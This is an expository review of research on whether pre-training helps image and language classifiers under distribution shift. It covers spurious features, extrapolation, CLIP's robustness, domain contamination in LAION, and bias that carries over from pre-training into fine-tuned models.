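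Editing tools can also change more than intended. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used an image-editing model to change people's hair colour to create training data, and found that it often altered skin tone and eye colour too. They solved this by keeping only the changes inside the hair region and blurring its border to avoid a visible edge. A test that edits images needs the same care, because otherwise a change in prediction might be due to eye colour rather than hair colour.

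A similar test can check for poor extrapolation. We could darken the daytime test photographs and see whether accuracy falls as much as it does on real night photographs, or brighten the night photographs and see whether accuracy recovers. If darkening has little effect, the errors on night photographs probably have another cause, such as a different mix of animals. But artificial darkening doesn't reproduce the grain and harsh flash of real night photographs, so a small effect is not conclusive.

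Existing tools for looking inside a network aren't reliable enough to show what it relies on. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, have shown some promise when the spurious feature is simple, but they often find nothing useful on data outside the training distribution.

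Some tools can also mistake a feature that merely accompanies a prediction for one that causes it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests for this mistake with a training set of 400 examples. One feature appeared in every positive example and no negative one, while a second appeared in 10% of the positive examples and 90% of the negative ones. A model should therefore learn either to ignore the second feature or to count it against a positive label. The test data reversed that feature's correlation with the label from −0.8 to about +0.6, so it tended to appear alongside positive predictions without causing them. A tool that only looks for features correlated with the model's predictions would wrongly identify it as a cause. Adding or removing the feature and checking whether the prediction changes would expose the error.

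## Does pre-training help with extrapolation and not with spurious features?

To test the rule of thumb, we need shifts whose cause we know. Comparing two real datasets gives only an estimate of what changed, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues first made shifts by editing ImageNet, which let them control every difference between the reference and shifted data. They then looked for the same pattern in existing test sets.

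### Four artificial shifts

Two of their shifts are in-support and two are out-of-support. The last column describes the effective robustness of the pre-trained models.

| Shift | Reference data | Shifted data | Type | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half the pictures have a tint specific to their class, the rest a random tint | Every picture has a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
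| Label shift | 500 randomly chosen classes supply 20% of the pictures, the other 500 supply 80% | The shares are reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | Ordinary pictures | Every picture has a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Ordinary pictures | Every picture is flipped top to bottom | Out-of-support | Substantial |

Each tinted pixel is a mixture of 75% its original colour and 25% the tint, so the object stays easy to recognise. A pure red tint, for example, turns a grey pixel with red, green and blue values of 120 into (154, 90, 90). In the spurious tint shift, a model that looked only at the tint could correctly classify about half the reference pictures, but it would do no better than guessing on the shifted ones. In the label shift, a model learns that some classes are four times as common as others, which hurts its performance when the frequencies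 reverse, even though there is no misleading feature.

The two tint shifts test the models on the same kind of picture and differ only in the training data. Pre-trained models had an advantage only when the training pictures had no tint. If they were simply better at ignoring a tint, they would have had an advantage in both tests.

As a baseline, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a vision transformer called ViT-B/32 from scratch. They compared it with two pre-trained models of the same design. One was CLIP, and the other was AugReg, named after the data augmentation and regularisation in its training. They fine-tuned these models in three ways:

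- **Full fine-tuning:** eight passes through the reference data.
- **Linear probing first:** four passes of linear probing, followed by full fine-tuning.
- **Zero-shot start:** full fine-tuning of a model that already worked as a zero-shot classifier. Only CLIP allows this.

They tried six learning rates for each model and kept the one with the best reference accuracy, because developers usually have no shifted data to guide the choice. The last two strategies are meant to stop fine-tuning from distorting what a model learned in pre-training, but neither made the models more robust to the in-support shifts than full fine-tuning alone.

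Pre-trained models thus lost about as much to the misleading tint as models trained from scratch to the same reference accuracy would.

The amount of fine-tuning also matters. When the researchers varied the training settings for the CLIP model with a zero-shot start, it had substantial effective robustness even to the spurious tint if the learning rate was low or it made few passes over the data. It could already do the task before it saw any class-specific tints, and light training changed it little. But these settings generally lowered its accuracy on both the reference and the shifted pictures, so a developer would have little reason to choose them. The model had little effective robustness at the settings that gave the best reference accuracy.

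The two out-of-support tests used only one tint strength and one complete flip. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) tested models over a wide range of shift strengths and found that their robustness could be inconsistent across them. Large pre-trained models such as CLIP were sensitive to even tiny shifts on tasks that were new to them. The gains on tinted and flipped pictures therefore show that pre-training can help with new inputs, but not how much it will help with a stronger shift or on another task.

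### Existing test sets, divided by support

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then used their density-ratio classifier to split each of three existing test sets into in-support and out-of-support pictures. They measured effective robustness separately on each part, using the 78 models trained from scratch and 55 pre-trained models from their first experiment.

| Test set | In-support pictures | Out-of-support pictures | Effective robustness, in-support | Effective robustness, out-of-support |
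|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very little | Very little |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Small | Much higher |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Small | Much higher |

The results for sketches and renditions fit the rule, although the in-support result for sketches comes from only 162 pictures in a test set with 1,000 classes. If a model classifies 70% of them correctly, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for the other 50,727. Averaging over 55 models barely reduces this error, because every model is tested on the same 162 pictures. Some of the error cancels when we compare models on the same pictures, but the test could still miss a modest gain. The 588 renditions give a standard error of about 1.9 points, so that result is more reliable.

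The researchers also tried to divide a set of video frames and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. With their classifier, they classified fewer than 50 pictures in each set as in-support, too few to measure accuracy.

Another possible problem is that the out-of-support pictures are harder. If the baseline models already classify the photo-like sketches well, pre-training has little room to improve on them, whatever the cause of the remaining errors. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues defined a picture's difficulty d as the share of 77 baseline models that misclassify it. They then gave each out-of-support picture the weight:

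p_in(d) / p_out(d)

Here p_in(d) and p_out(d) are the fractions of in-support and out-of-support pictures that have difficulty d. Suppose half the in-support pictures are easy and half are hard, while the out-of-support pictures are 20% easy and 80% hard. Each easy out-of-support picture then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each hard one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A model that classifies 90% of the easy out-of-support pictures and 40% of the hard ones correctly has a plain accuracy of 50% and a reweighted accuracy of 65%.

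Effective robustness on the out-of-support pictures fell after this correction, so difficulty explained part of the gap. But it was still very high for sketches and renditions, and much higher than on the in-support pictures. The correction makes the two sets of pictures equally hard for the baseline models, but they may be hard for different reasons. Some in-support errors may come from wrong labels or from pictures that show several objects, which pre-training would not fix.

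On ImageNet-V2, pre-training gave very little effective robustness even on the 8,080 pictures that the classifier labeled out-of-support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these pictures look so much like ImageNet that poor extrapolation causes few of the errors, and that models lose accuracy because ImageNet-V2 has more difficult examples. This is plausible, but it means the out-of-support label doesn't predict a gain. The rule is only that pre-training *can* help with extrapolation, so the lack of a gain on new inputs isn't evidence against it, and only a gain on familiar inputs could be.

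The divided test sets are better evidence for the rule's claim about extrapolation than for its claim about spurious features, because nobody knows whether any misleading correlation in ImageNet changed in the in-support parts. The main evidence on spurious features comes from the artificial tint and a hair-colour task in which the misleading feature is gender.

### Broader benefits in other comparisons

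Other comparisons suggest that the benefits of pre-training are not so clearly limited to extrapolation. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) describes data by attributes such as shape and colour, and covers spurious correlations and attributes with little or no training data. If the task is to name a shape, for example, the test set might include a colour never seen in training, or the training set might contain very few red circles while the test set contains every combination equally often. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the study found pre-training often improves performance under these shifts, while most other methods help mainly in particular settings.

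*An Analysis of Model Robustness* (2025) evaluated 26 methods, from simple image alterations to zero-shot use of large pre-trained models, on eight datasets. Across more than 100,000 trained models, those that generalised better under one kind of shift tended to generalise better under others too. Combining shifts, such as a new domain and a spurious correlation, usually lowered performance further.

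Neither result necessarily contradicts the rule. A model that is better at recognising shapes in general will probably do better on both green shapes and red circles, and effective robustness is designed to remove that general improvement. The red circles are a harder case for the rule, because a pre-trained model might learn more from those few circles than a model trained from scratch.

### Language models and rare counterexamples

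In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found this kind of advantage in text. They studied two tasks in which shared words are a misleading clue.

In the first task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The training set, MNLI, has 393,000 pairs of sentences, and the second sentence usually follows from the first when it reuses the same words. The test set, HANS, contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply "The manager saw the tourists", although every word of the second sentence is in the first.

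In the second task, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. In the 364,000 training pairs, from the QQP dataset, questions with the same words nearly always mean the same thing. The 677 test pairs, from the PAWS dataset, include questions whose meaning changes when two words are swapped. For example, swapping "smart" and "dumb" changes the meaning of a question about whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb.

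Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model pre-trained on 16 GB of text, and two sizes of RoBERTa, which has the same design but was pre-trained on ten times as much text. They also trained the smaller BERT from scratch. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Those for ESIM, a network without pre-training, come from earlier work.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
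| BERT base, from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM, no pre-training | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the models without pre-training did no better than guessing. Every pre-trained model did better, and the largest reached 77.1%. On PAWS, pre-training made almost no difference, and every model scored below 50%.

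Tu and colleagues reported plain accuracy, so part of the gain on HANS could come from higher overall accuracy on the task, though probably not all of it. On MNLI, ESIM was 10 points more accurate than BERT without pre-training, but it was no better on HANS. Earlier work that fine-tuned BERT base for fewer passes got 84.0% on MNLI, almost the same as Tu and colleagues' score, but only 53.8% on HANS. MNLI accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of HANS accuracy, and we couldn't calculate a meaningful effective robustness from these results.

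Tu and colleagues propose that pre-training helps because the training data contain a few exceptions to the misleading pattern, and pre-trained models learn more from them. MNLI has 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it, about one pair in 540. QQP has 247 pairs of questions with the same words but different meanings, about one in 1,470.

To test the explanation, they removed MNLI pairs whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first, starting with the pairs that share the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pre-trained models were close to chance, like the models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 pure exceptions, so the models probably also learned from pairs that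 share most of their words.

The gains were also largest where the data had the most exceptions. HANS has three categories of misleading pair, and 85% of the 727 exceptions belong to one of them, lexical overlap. BERT base scored 75.8% on that category, compared with 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two.

### Why the exceptions helped on one task only

The exceptions in QQP are rarer than those in MNLI, and the pattern they illustrate is also harder to learn. Tu and colleagues trained the pre-trained models directly on 11,990 examples from HANS and, separately, on 11,990 from PAWS. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, whose sentences come from a small number of templates. On PAWS they improved slowly and struggled to reach 90% even with the full set. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words versus 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar. A few hundred exceptions can therefore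 be enough for a model to learn an easy pattern but far too few for a harder one.

Training on other datasets alongside QQP made the exceptions in QQP more useful. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT base on QQP together with several related datasets, its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 exceptions from QQP lowered this to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing the 727 exceptions from MNLI, one of the added datasets, had about as small an effect as removing the random pairs. Most of the improvement depended on the 228 exceptions in QQP, the main task's own training data.

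Longer fine-tuning helped too. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI and QQP examples stopped rising after about three passes, but accuracy on the difficult test sets kept rising until about the tenth. In the tint experiment, by contrast, lighter fine-tuning made CLIP more robust, probably because the two models had different starting points. CLIP was already a working classifier and had not been trained on the misleading tints, so further training could only teach it to use them. BERT started with a random final layer and had to learn the task from the skewed data, and it needed more time to learn the exceptions than the common pattern.

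### Is learning from exceptions a form of extrapolation?

In the tint experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the share of reference pictures with a class-specific tint. Effective robustness stayed close to zero at most levels but was higher at 90%. They argue that at 90%, randomly tinted pictures were so rare that the shift was close to out-of-support, and that pre-trained models extrapolated better from the few that remained. They interpret the results on HANS the same way. In their view, pre-training can help somewhat in such cases but can't remove the underlying bias.

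Tu and colleagues conclude almost the opposite from their own results, that pre-training does not enable extrapolation. Much of the disagreement is about what "extrapolation" means. Tu and colleagues use it for patterns that never occur in the training data, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use it for generalising from a few examples to similar ones.

The broader meaning is reasonable, but it makes the rule difficult to test. If pre-training helps with a shift that looked in-support, someone can always say afterwards that the exceptions were rare enough to make the shift almost out-of-support. To get a firm prediction from the rule, we have to decide in advance how rare the exceptions must be for a shift to count as almost out-of-support.

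One candidate boundary is the density ratio of 0.2 that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to divide the real test sets, which we can also apply to their artificial shifts. In the shifted data for the spurious tint, almost every picture has a tint other than its class's own. If a share p of the reference pictures have their class's tint, pictures with a different tint are about 1 − p times as common in the reference data as in the shifted data. For the label shift, we compare how common pictures from the rare classes are. If these classes make up a share q of the reference pictures and 1 − q of the shifted ones, the ratio is q/(1 − q).

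| Shift | Density ratio | Side of the 0.2 boundary | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tint, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | In-support | Close to zero |
| Tint, p = 0.9 | 0.10 | Out-of-support | Higher |
| Label shift, q = 0.2 | 0.25 | In-support | Close to zero |
| Label shift, q = 0.15 | 0.18 | Out-of-support | Slightly negative |
| Label shift, q = 0.1 | 0.11 | Out-of-support | Slightly negative |

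The boundary works for the tint but not for the label shift. The last two rows are weak evidence because the baseline models didn't fit a line well under those shifts, but they don't suggest that rarity alone produces a gain. Fine-tuning CLIP on the hair-colour task also gave very little effective robustness, even though blond men make up fewer than 1% of the training pictures.

The boundary also conflicts with the standard example of an in-support shift, because the outdoor cats have a density ratio of 0.11, almost the same as the pictures in the tint exception. If one exception in ten is rare enough to count as extrapolation, the reversed cats and dogs are no longer a clear case where pre-training should fail.

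We can test this idea by varying the number of exceptions. When there are many, a model trained from scratch can learn from them too, so pre-training should add little beyond its effect on reference accuracy. As exceptions become rarer, the pre-trained model should gain an advantage because it needs fewer of them. With no exceptions, the advantage should disappear, unless the model's starting point already leads it to ignore the misleading feature. If a pre-trained model kept a large advantage when exceptions were common, that would count against this version of the rule.

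The tint experiment is consistent with the first part of this prediction, and the removal of exceptions from MNLI is consistent with the last part, but the two experiments use different tasks, models and measures. A stronger test would train both kinds of model on one task with many different proportions of exceptions, from none to an even balance. It would also need several patterns of different difficulty, since results on HANS and PAWS show that the useful number of exceptions varies.

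Pre-training also does not always help with extrapolation. When training contained no example that broke the pattern, the pre-trained models fell to around chance on pairs like those in HANS. Those pairs are out-of-support in that case, which is where pre-training might be expected to help most. Pre-training seems to help on new inputs when the reference data don't determine how to treat them, as with flipped pictures, but it may not help when the pattern in the reference data consistently gives the wrong answer for them.

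### Biased data in later training

Today's language models usually go through further training after pre-training, to make them follow instructions and give correct answers. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added misleading patterns to the data for this stage. They used three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, all of which had already been trained to follow instructions, and compared three methods:

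- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- **Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)** uses pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the better one.
- **Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO)** also uses good and bad answers, with an objective based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

The tasks were arithmetic word problems, questions about a document, and writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. Some patterns attached an irrelevant clue, such as a date, to the good answers. Others restricted the data, for example by making every correct answer a number from 1 to 5. Each pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples. Shuieh and colleagues trained three models on each of the nine patterns, at both levels and with three methods, and tested the resulting 162 models on a wider range of questions.

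The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, in per cent, first with 10% and then with 90% of the examples affected.

| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, good answers contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents, good answers contain certain words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
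| Documents, good answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents, answers come late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents, good answers are all "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing, answers use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Average accuracy on the other two writing patterns was at most 13.3% at either level, so we can learn little from them about the effect of the bias.

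Training on "no answer" reduced accuracy the most. With supervised fine-tuning, even the 70-billion-parameter model dropped from 47.2% to 7.0%, so a large pre-trained model can still pick up a harmful bias from later training. The irrelevant words and dates hardly changed accuracy, but this doesn't show that the models ignored them, because a solution that needlessly includes the word "number" can still give the right result and be counted as correct. To test whether a model treats the word as a sign of correctness, we would need cases where including it leads to a wrong answer.

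Shuieh and colleagues didn't train any model from scratch, so their results can't show whether pre-training made the harm smaller. It is also uncertain from their results which training method is the most robust, because the methods didn't train the models equally. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data while the other methods made one, and its learning rate was about seven times that of DPO and four times that of KTO. This heavier training may partly explain why supervised fine-tuning had a larger fall on the "no answer" data.

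## Has the pre-trained model already seen the new domain?

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, pre-training helped most clearly on sketches and other renditions, which are unlike almost everything in ImageNet. But the web has many drawings, and some of the models had been pre-trained on billions of web images, so they may have done well on the test sketches because they had already trained on other sketches. The rule of thumb defines extrapolation relative to the reference data, so the gain counts as better extrapolation whether or not the models had seen sketches in pre-training. A developer whose new data are also unlike the pre-training data may not get the same gain.

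### Why CLIP is robust

Without any fine-tuning, OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, half as much as typical ImageNet models. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the reason. CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways, and they considered five:

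- **Amount of data.** Miller and colleagues, among others, had already ruled this out, since it only moves a model along the accuracy line.
- **Captions in training.** They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. A CLIP model trained on these captions was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same photographs with class labels.
- **Text descriptions at test time.** They tried over a hundred ways of wording the descriptions. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.
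- **The contrastive loss**, which trains a model to give matching items similar representations. Models trained this way on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness.
- **The choice of images.** They trained a model on 15 million YFCC images without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It was nearly as accurate as CLIP trained on the full YFCC data (35.7% against 37.9% on ImageNet) and about as robust.

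The training images were therefore the main cause, but these experiments don't show which of their properties matters. A web collection has more varied photographs than ImageNet, which might teach a model to recognise objects in any style, but it also has more drawings.

### Removing near-copies of the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked whether the training data contained the test images. They found that LAION-400M has near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch pictures, while ImageNet's training set has near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

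They then combined ImageNet with 200 million LAION images and removed the 8.3 million images that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. When they retrained CLIP on the rest, its accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% that the line for ImageNet models predicts. They concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

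However, this method leaves most drawings in place. For a test sketch of a dog, it removes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 11 million renditions remained. They distinguish copies of test images in the training data from *domain contamination*, the presence of other images from the test domain.

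### Separating photographs from renditions

Measuring the effect of domain contamination required removing renditions of every kind of object. Texture separates the two domains. An image that keeps fine surface detail is *natural*, even if it is grainy or has a fake background, and one with flat or simplified textures is a *rendition*. Images with elements of both, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible back, are *ambiguous*.

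The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the LAION images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. The test sets were also mixed. Of the 1,000 ImageNet-R images, for example, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

They used the labels to compare four ways of building a domain classifier, all based on a large CLIP model. Drawings left among the photographs would spoil the experiment, while discarding some photographs would only leave less data. They therefore set each classifier so that 98% of the images it assigned to a domain belonged there, and compared how many of that domain's images it found. The table shows the results for the best version of each method.

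| Method | Natural images found | Renditions found |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP fine-tuned to choose among the three labels | 41% | 27% |
| Density ratio, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it | 8% | 35% |
| Labels of the images most similar in style | 26% | 26% |
| Comparison with the average image of each domain | 35% | 11% |

They chose the fine-tuned model to find natural images and the density-ratio classifier to find renditions. Filtering 200 million LAION images this way produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. At these strict settings, renditions made up 7.9% of LAION and 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. At ordinary settings, they made up 13.9% of LAION and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set.

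### Training without renditions

The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural and on three other datasets of the same size. They removed images of the wrong domain from five natural and seven rendition test sets, then tested the models on them zero-shot.

| Training set, 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
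| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, although it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The true effect may be larger. If 2% of LAION-Natural is misclassified, it still contains about a million images that are not clearly natural, and any renditions among them would have helped the model.

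LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, which make up at least a quarter of the random sample, so the first two rows alone don't show that renditions caused the difference in accuracy. The mixed sets are better evidence because they add only renditions, yet accuracy more than doubles. But the researchers did not control which objects appeared in each set, so some of the gain could come from renditions that happen to show more of the tested objects.

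Relative to ImageNet models, the LAION-Natural model had about as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION when tested on natural images, but much less when tested on renditions. The varied photographs therefore made the model more robust, but mainly to other unusual photographs.

### Does more data close the gap?

With enough photographs, a model might learn to recognise drawings without training on any. To check, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained pairs of models on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images. In each pair, one model used only natural images and the other used a random sample of LAION. They then divided the first model's accuracy by the second's:

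relative accuracy = accuracy(natural images only) / accuracy(random sample of the same size)

The ratio was around 1 or higher on the natural test sets and about 0.4 on most of the rendition sets. It hardly changed with the amount of data, so the model trained only on photographs did not catch up with its partner on renditions. Its accuracy on them still improved. At a constant ratio of 0.4, for example, a model's accuracy rises from 8% to 16% when its partner's rises from 20% to 40%.

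The researchers expect the same result at larger scales, and the steady ratio over a 14-fold range of data supports this. However, their largest dataset is only a seventh the size of the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP, and all their models used one fairly small architecture, ViT-B/32. They also studied only one way of dividing images into domains. The result may be different for new hospitals or wildlife cameras, where the old and new images are all photographs and the differences between them are harder to define.

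Fairly few renditions are enough to recover the lost accuracy. The random sample contained roughly 4.5 to 8 million, and training on it gave almost the same accuracy on renditions as training on the set with 16 million. Another experiment added renditions to natural sets of different sizes. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so models do learn something about drawings from photographs. Still, adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

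### New styles and new combinations

A model might also learn to handle one style by training on others. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by controlling which styles a CLIP model trained on and which objects appeared in each style. They started with the captioned ImageNet photographs that Fang and colleagues collected, and added images from DomainNet, which covers 345 classes in six styles. They tested the models on 15 classes, including lions, pizzas and saxophones, in one style at a time. Every model had trained on photographs of all 15 classes.

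The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. "Doodles" are the very simple drawings that DomainNet calls quickdraw.

| Training data | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the four other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs, and the tested style for the other 330 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
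| All of the above | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All of the above, and the 15 classes in the tested style | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Training on other styles, without adding any sketches, raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. This closed about 43% of the gap to the 44.3% that a model reached after training on sketches of the tested classes. Related styles such as clip art and paintings helped most and contributed much of the gain, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly reduced accuracy.

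Training on sketches of the other 330 classes did not help the model recognise sketches of the 15 tested ones; accuracy was 28.1% with those sketches and 30.1% without them. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the sketch style had become a spurious feature. Every sketch in training belonged to one of the 330 classes, so the model could learn that a sketch never shows one of the tested classes, such as a lion or a pizza.

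To test this explanation, they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, because the model could now learn what sketches look like without learning to prefer the wrong answers. Ordinary classifiers trained on class labels also improved, from 22.2% to 30.1%. So when pre-training data cover a new domain only for some classes, they can add a bias toward those classes.

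This may also explain why removing near-copies hurt performance so little in the 2023 experiment. CLIP had still seen sketches of other objects and photographs of the tested objects, and could partly combine the two.

Doodles are the clearest failure. A model trained on doodles of 330 classes correctly classified 50.7% of new doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the 15 held-out classes. Removing words such as "doodle" from the captions didn't help. The researchers compared the neurons that mattered most for each style and found that doodles shared fewer of them with the other styles. They suggest that the network processes doodles separately, so what it learns about lions from photographs doesn't carry over to doodles of them. The comparison fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the separation causes the failure.

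These models were small and trained on roughly 0.5 to 10 million images. The largest base dataset already contained many sketches and some clip art. With that dataset, models trained on all the other styles did slightly better when their training data also included the tested style for the other classes. The harm from partial coverage may therefore be smaller in large web collections.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

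Models trained on web data can also handle some images of kinds that are rare on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) distorts photographs in six ways chosen to be rare even in web collections, and tests how well models sort them into 16 classes. The table shows accuracy on three of the distortions for a large model pre-trained on two billion captioned images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Random guessing would score about 6%.

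| Distortion | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on the six distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of lighter and darker squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Mosaic made of small unrelated pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers covering parts of the image | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The model must have generalised to some extent, unless similar distortions were more common in its training data than the researchers believe. They had no direct count, but their evidence is that, by a standard measure of distance between sets of images, LAION was farther from these pictures (about 70) than from an older test set of blurred and noisy photographs (about 40). For each distortion, the best model matched or beat the best of 19 human participants overall, though people did better on some of the strongest distortions.

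This is useful to set against the results on renditions, but we would need the model's effective robustness to know how much of the ability comes from pre-training. The distorted images are also made from photographs, so a model may be able to use the parts that remain intact.

### What this means for fine-tuned models

The experiments on LAION-Natural and DomainNet mostly tested models without fine-tuning, while the rule of thumb is about fine-tuned models. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* tests fine-tuned models. It splits the test images from five collections by how closely CLIP matched each image to its correct label *before* fine-tuning. CLIPood, a method that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP, scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the rest.

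The poorly matched images were also harder for models trained on the new domain itself, which scored 91.0% on the well-matched images and 75.8% on the poorly matched ones. CLIPood scored 6.3 points lower than these models on the well-matched images and 18.7 points lower on the poorly matched ones. Fine-tuning mostly preserved what CLIP could already do and added less where CLIP had been weak.

The paper calls the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but the division reflects what CLIP had learned rather than what its training data contained. An image's similarity to its closest match in LAION-400M only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. As with the doodles, a model doesn't necessarily learn to use the relevant images in its pre-training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) takes the results on domain contamination as a reason to develop different fine-tuning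 methods for data that are new even to CLIP.

The linear theory also implies that coverage in pre-training matters. If pre-training is itself a logistic regression that meets the theorem's conditions, we can apply the theorem twice:

ŵ = w*_ref + proj_⊥ref(w*_pre + proj_⊥pre w₀)

Here w₀ is the random starting point, w*_pre depends only on the pre-training data, and each projection keeps the directions in which the corresponding dataset doesn't vary. In a direction where neither dataset varies, the final weight keeps its random value from w₀. If darkness is zero in every pre-training and reference photograph, pre-training gives the model no useful weight for darkness. This limit is less strict for deep networks, which can carry features over from related inputs, as they did from clip art to sketches.

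Pre-training therefore helps a fine-tuned model handle inputs outside its reference data, but mostly inputs of kinds that the pre-training data covered. A cat and dog classifier fine-tuned on daytime photographs is likely to benefit from web pre-training when used at night, because people post many night photographs of their pets. It will probably benefit less on thermal camera images, which are much rarer on the web.

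## Do pre-trained models have spurious features of their own?

Pre-training data cover kinds of input that the reference data lack, but they also contain misleading correlations. If people often appear with dogs in pre-training and rarely with cats, a model may treat people as a sign of a dog. It may still do so after fine-tuning on photographs without people. A developer who looked for spurious features only in the reference data would miss this one.

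*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) calls this *bias transfer*. The linear theory predicts it, because fine-tuning leaves the weight on people unchanged if no reference photograph contains a person.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Salman and colleagues first planted a bias by adding a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures and training a network on the result. They then fine-tuned the network on other tasks whose pictures had no yellow squares. When they added the square to test pictures that the network had classified correctly, its predictions became wrong more often than those of a network pre-trained on unaltered ImageNet. The effect was strong when they fine-tuned only the final layer and weaker when they fine-tuned the whole network. Marking a small share of the pictures was enough to produce the effect, and marking more did not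 consistently strengthen it.

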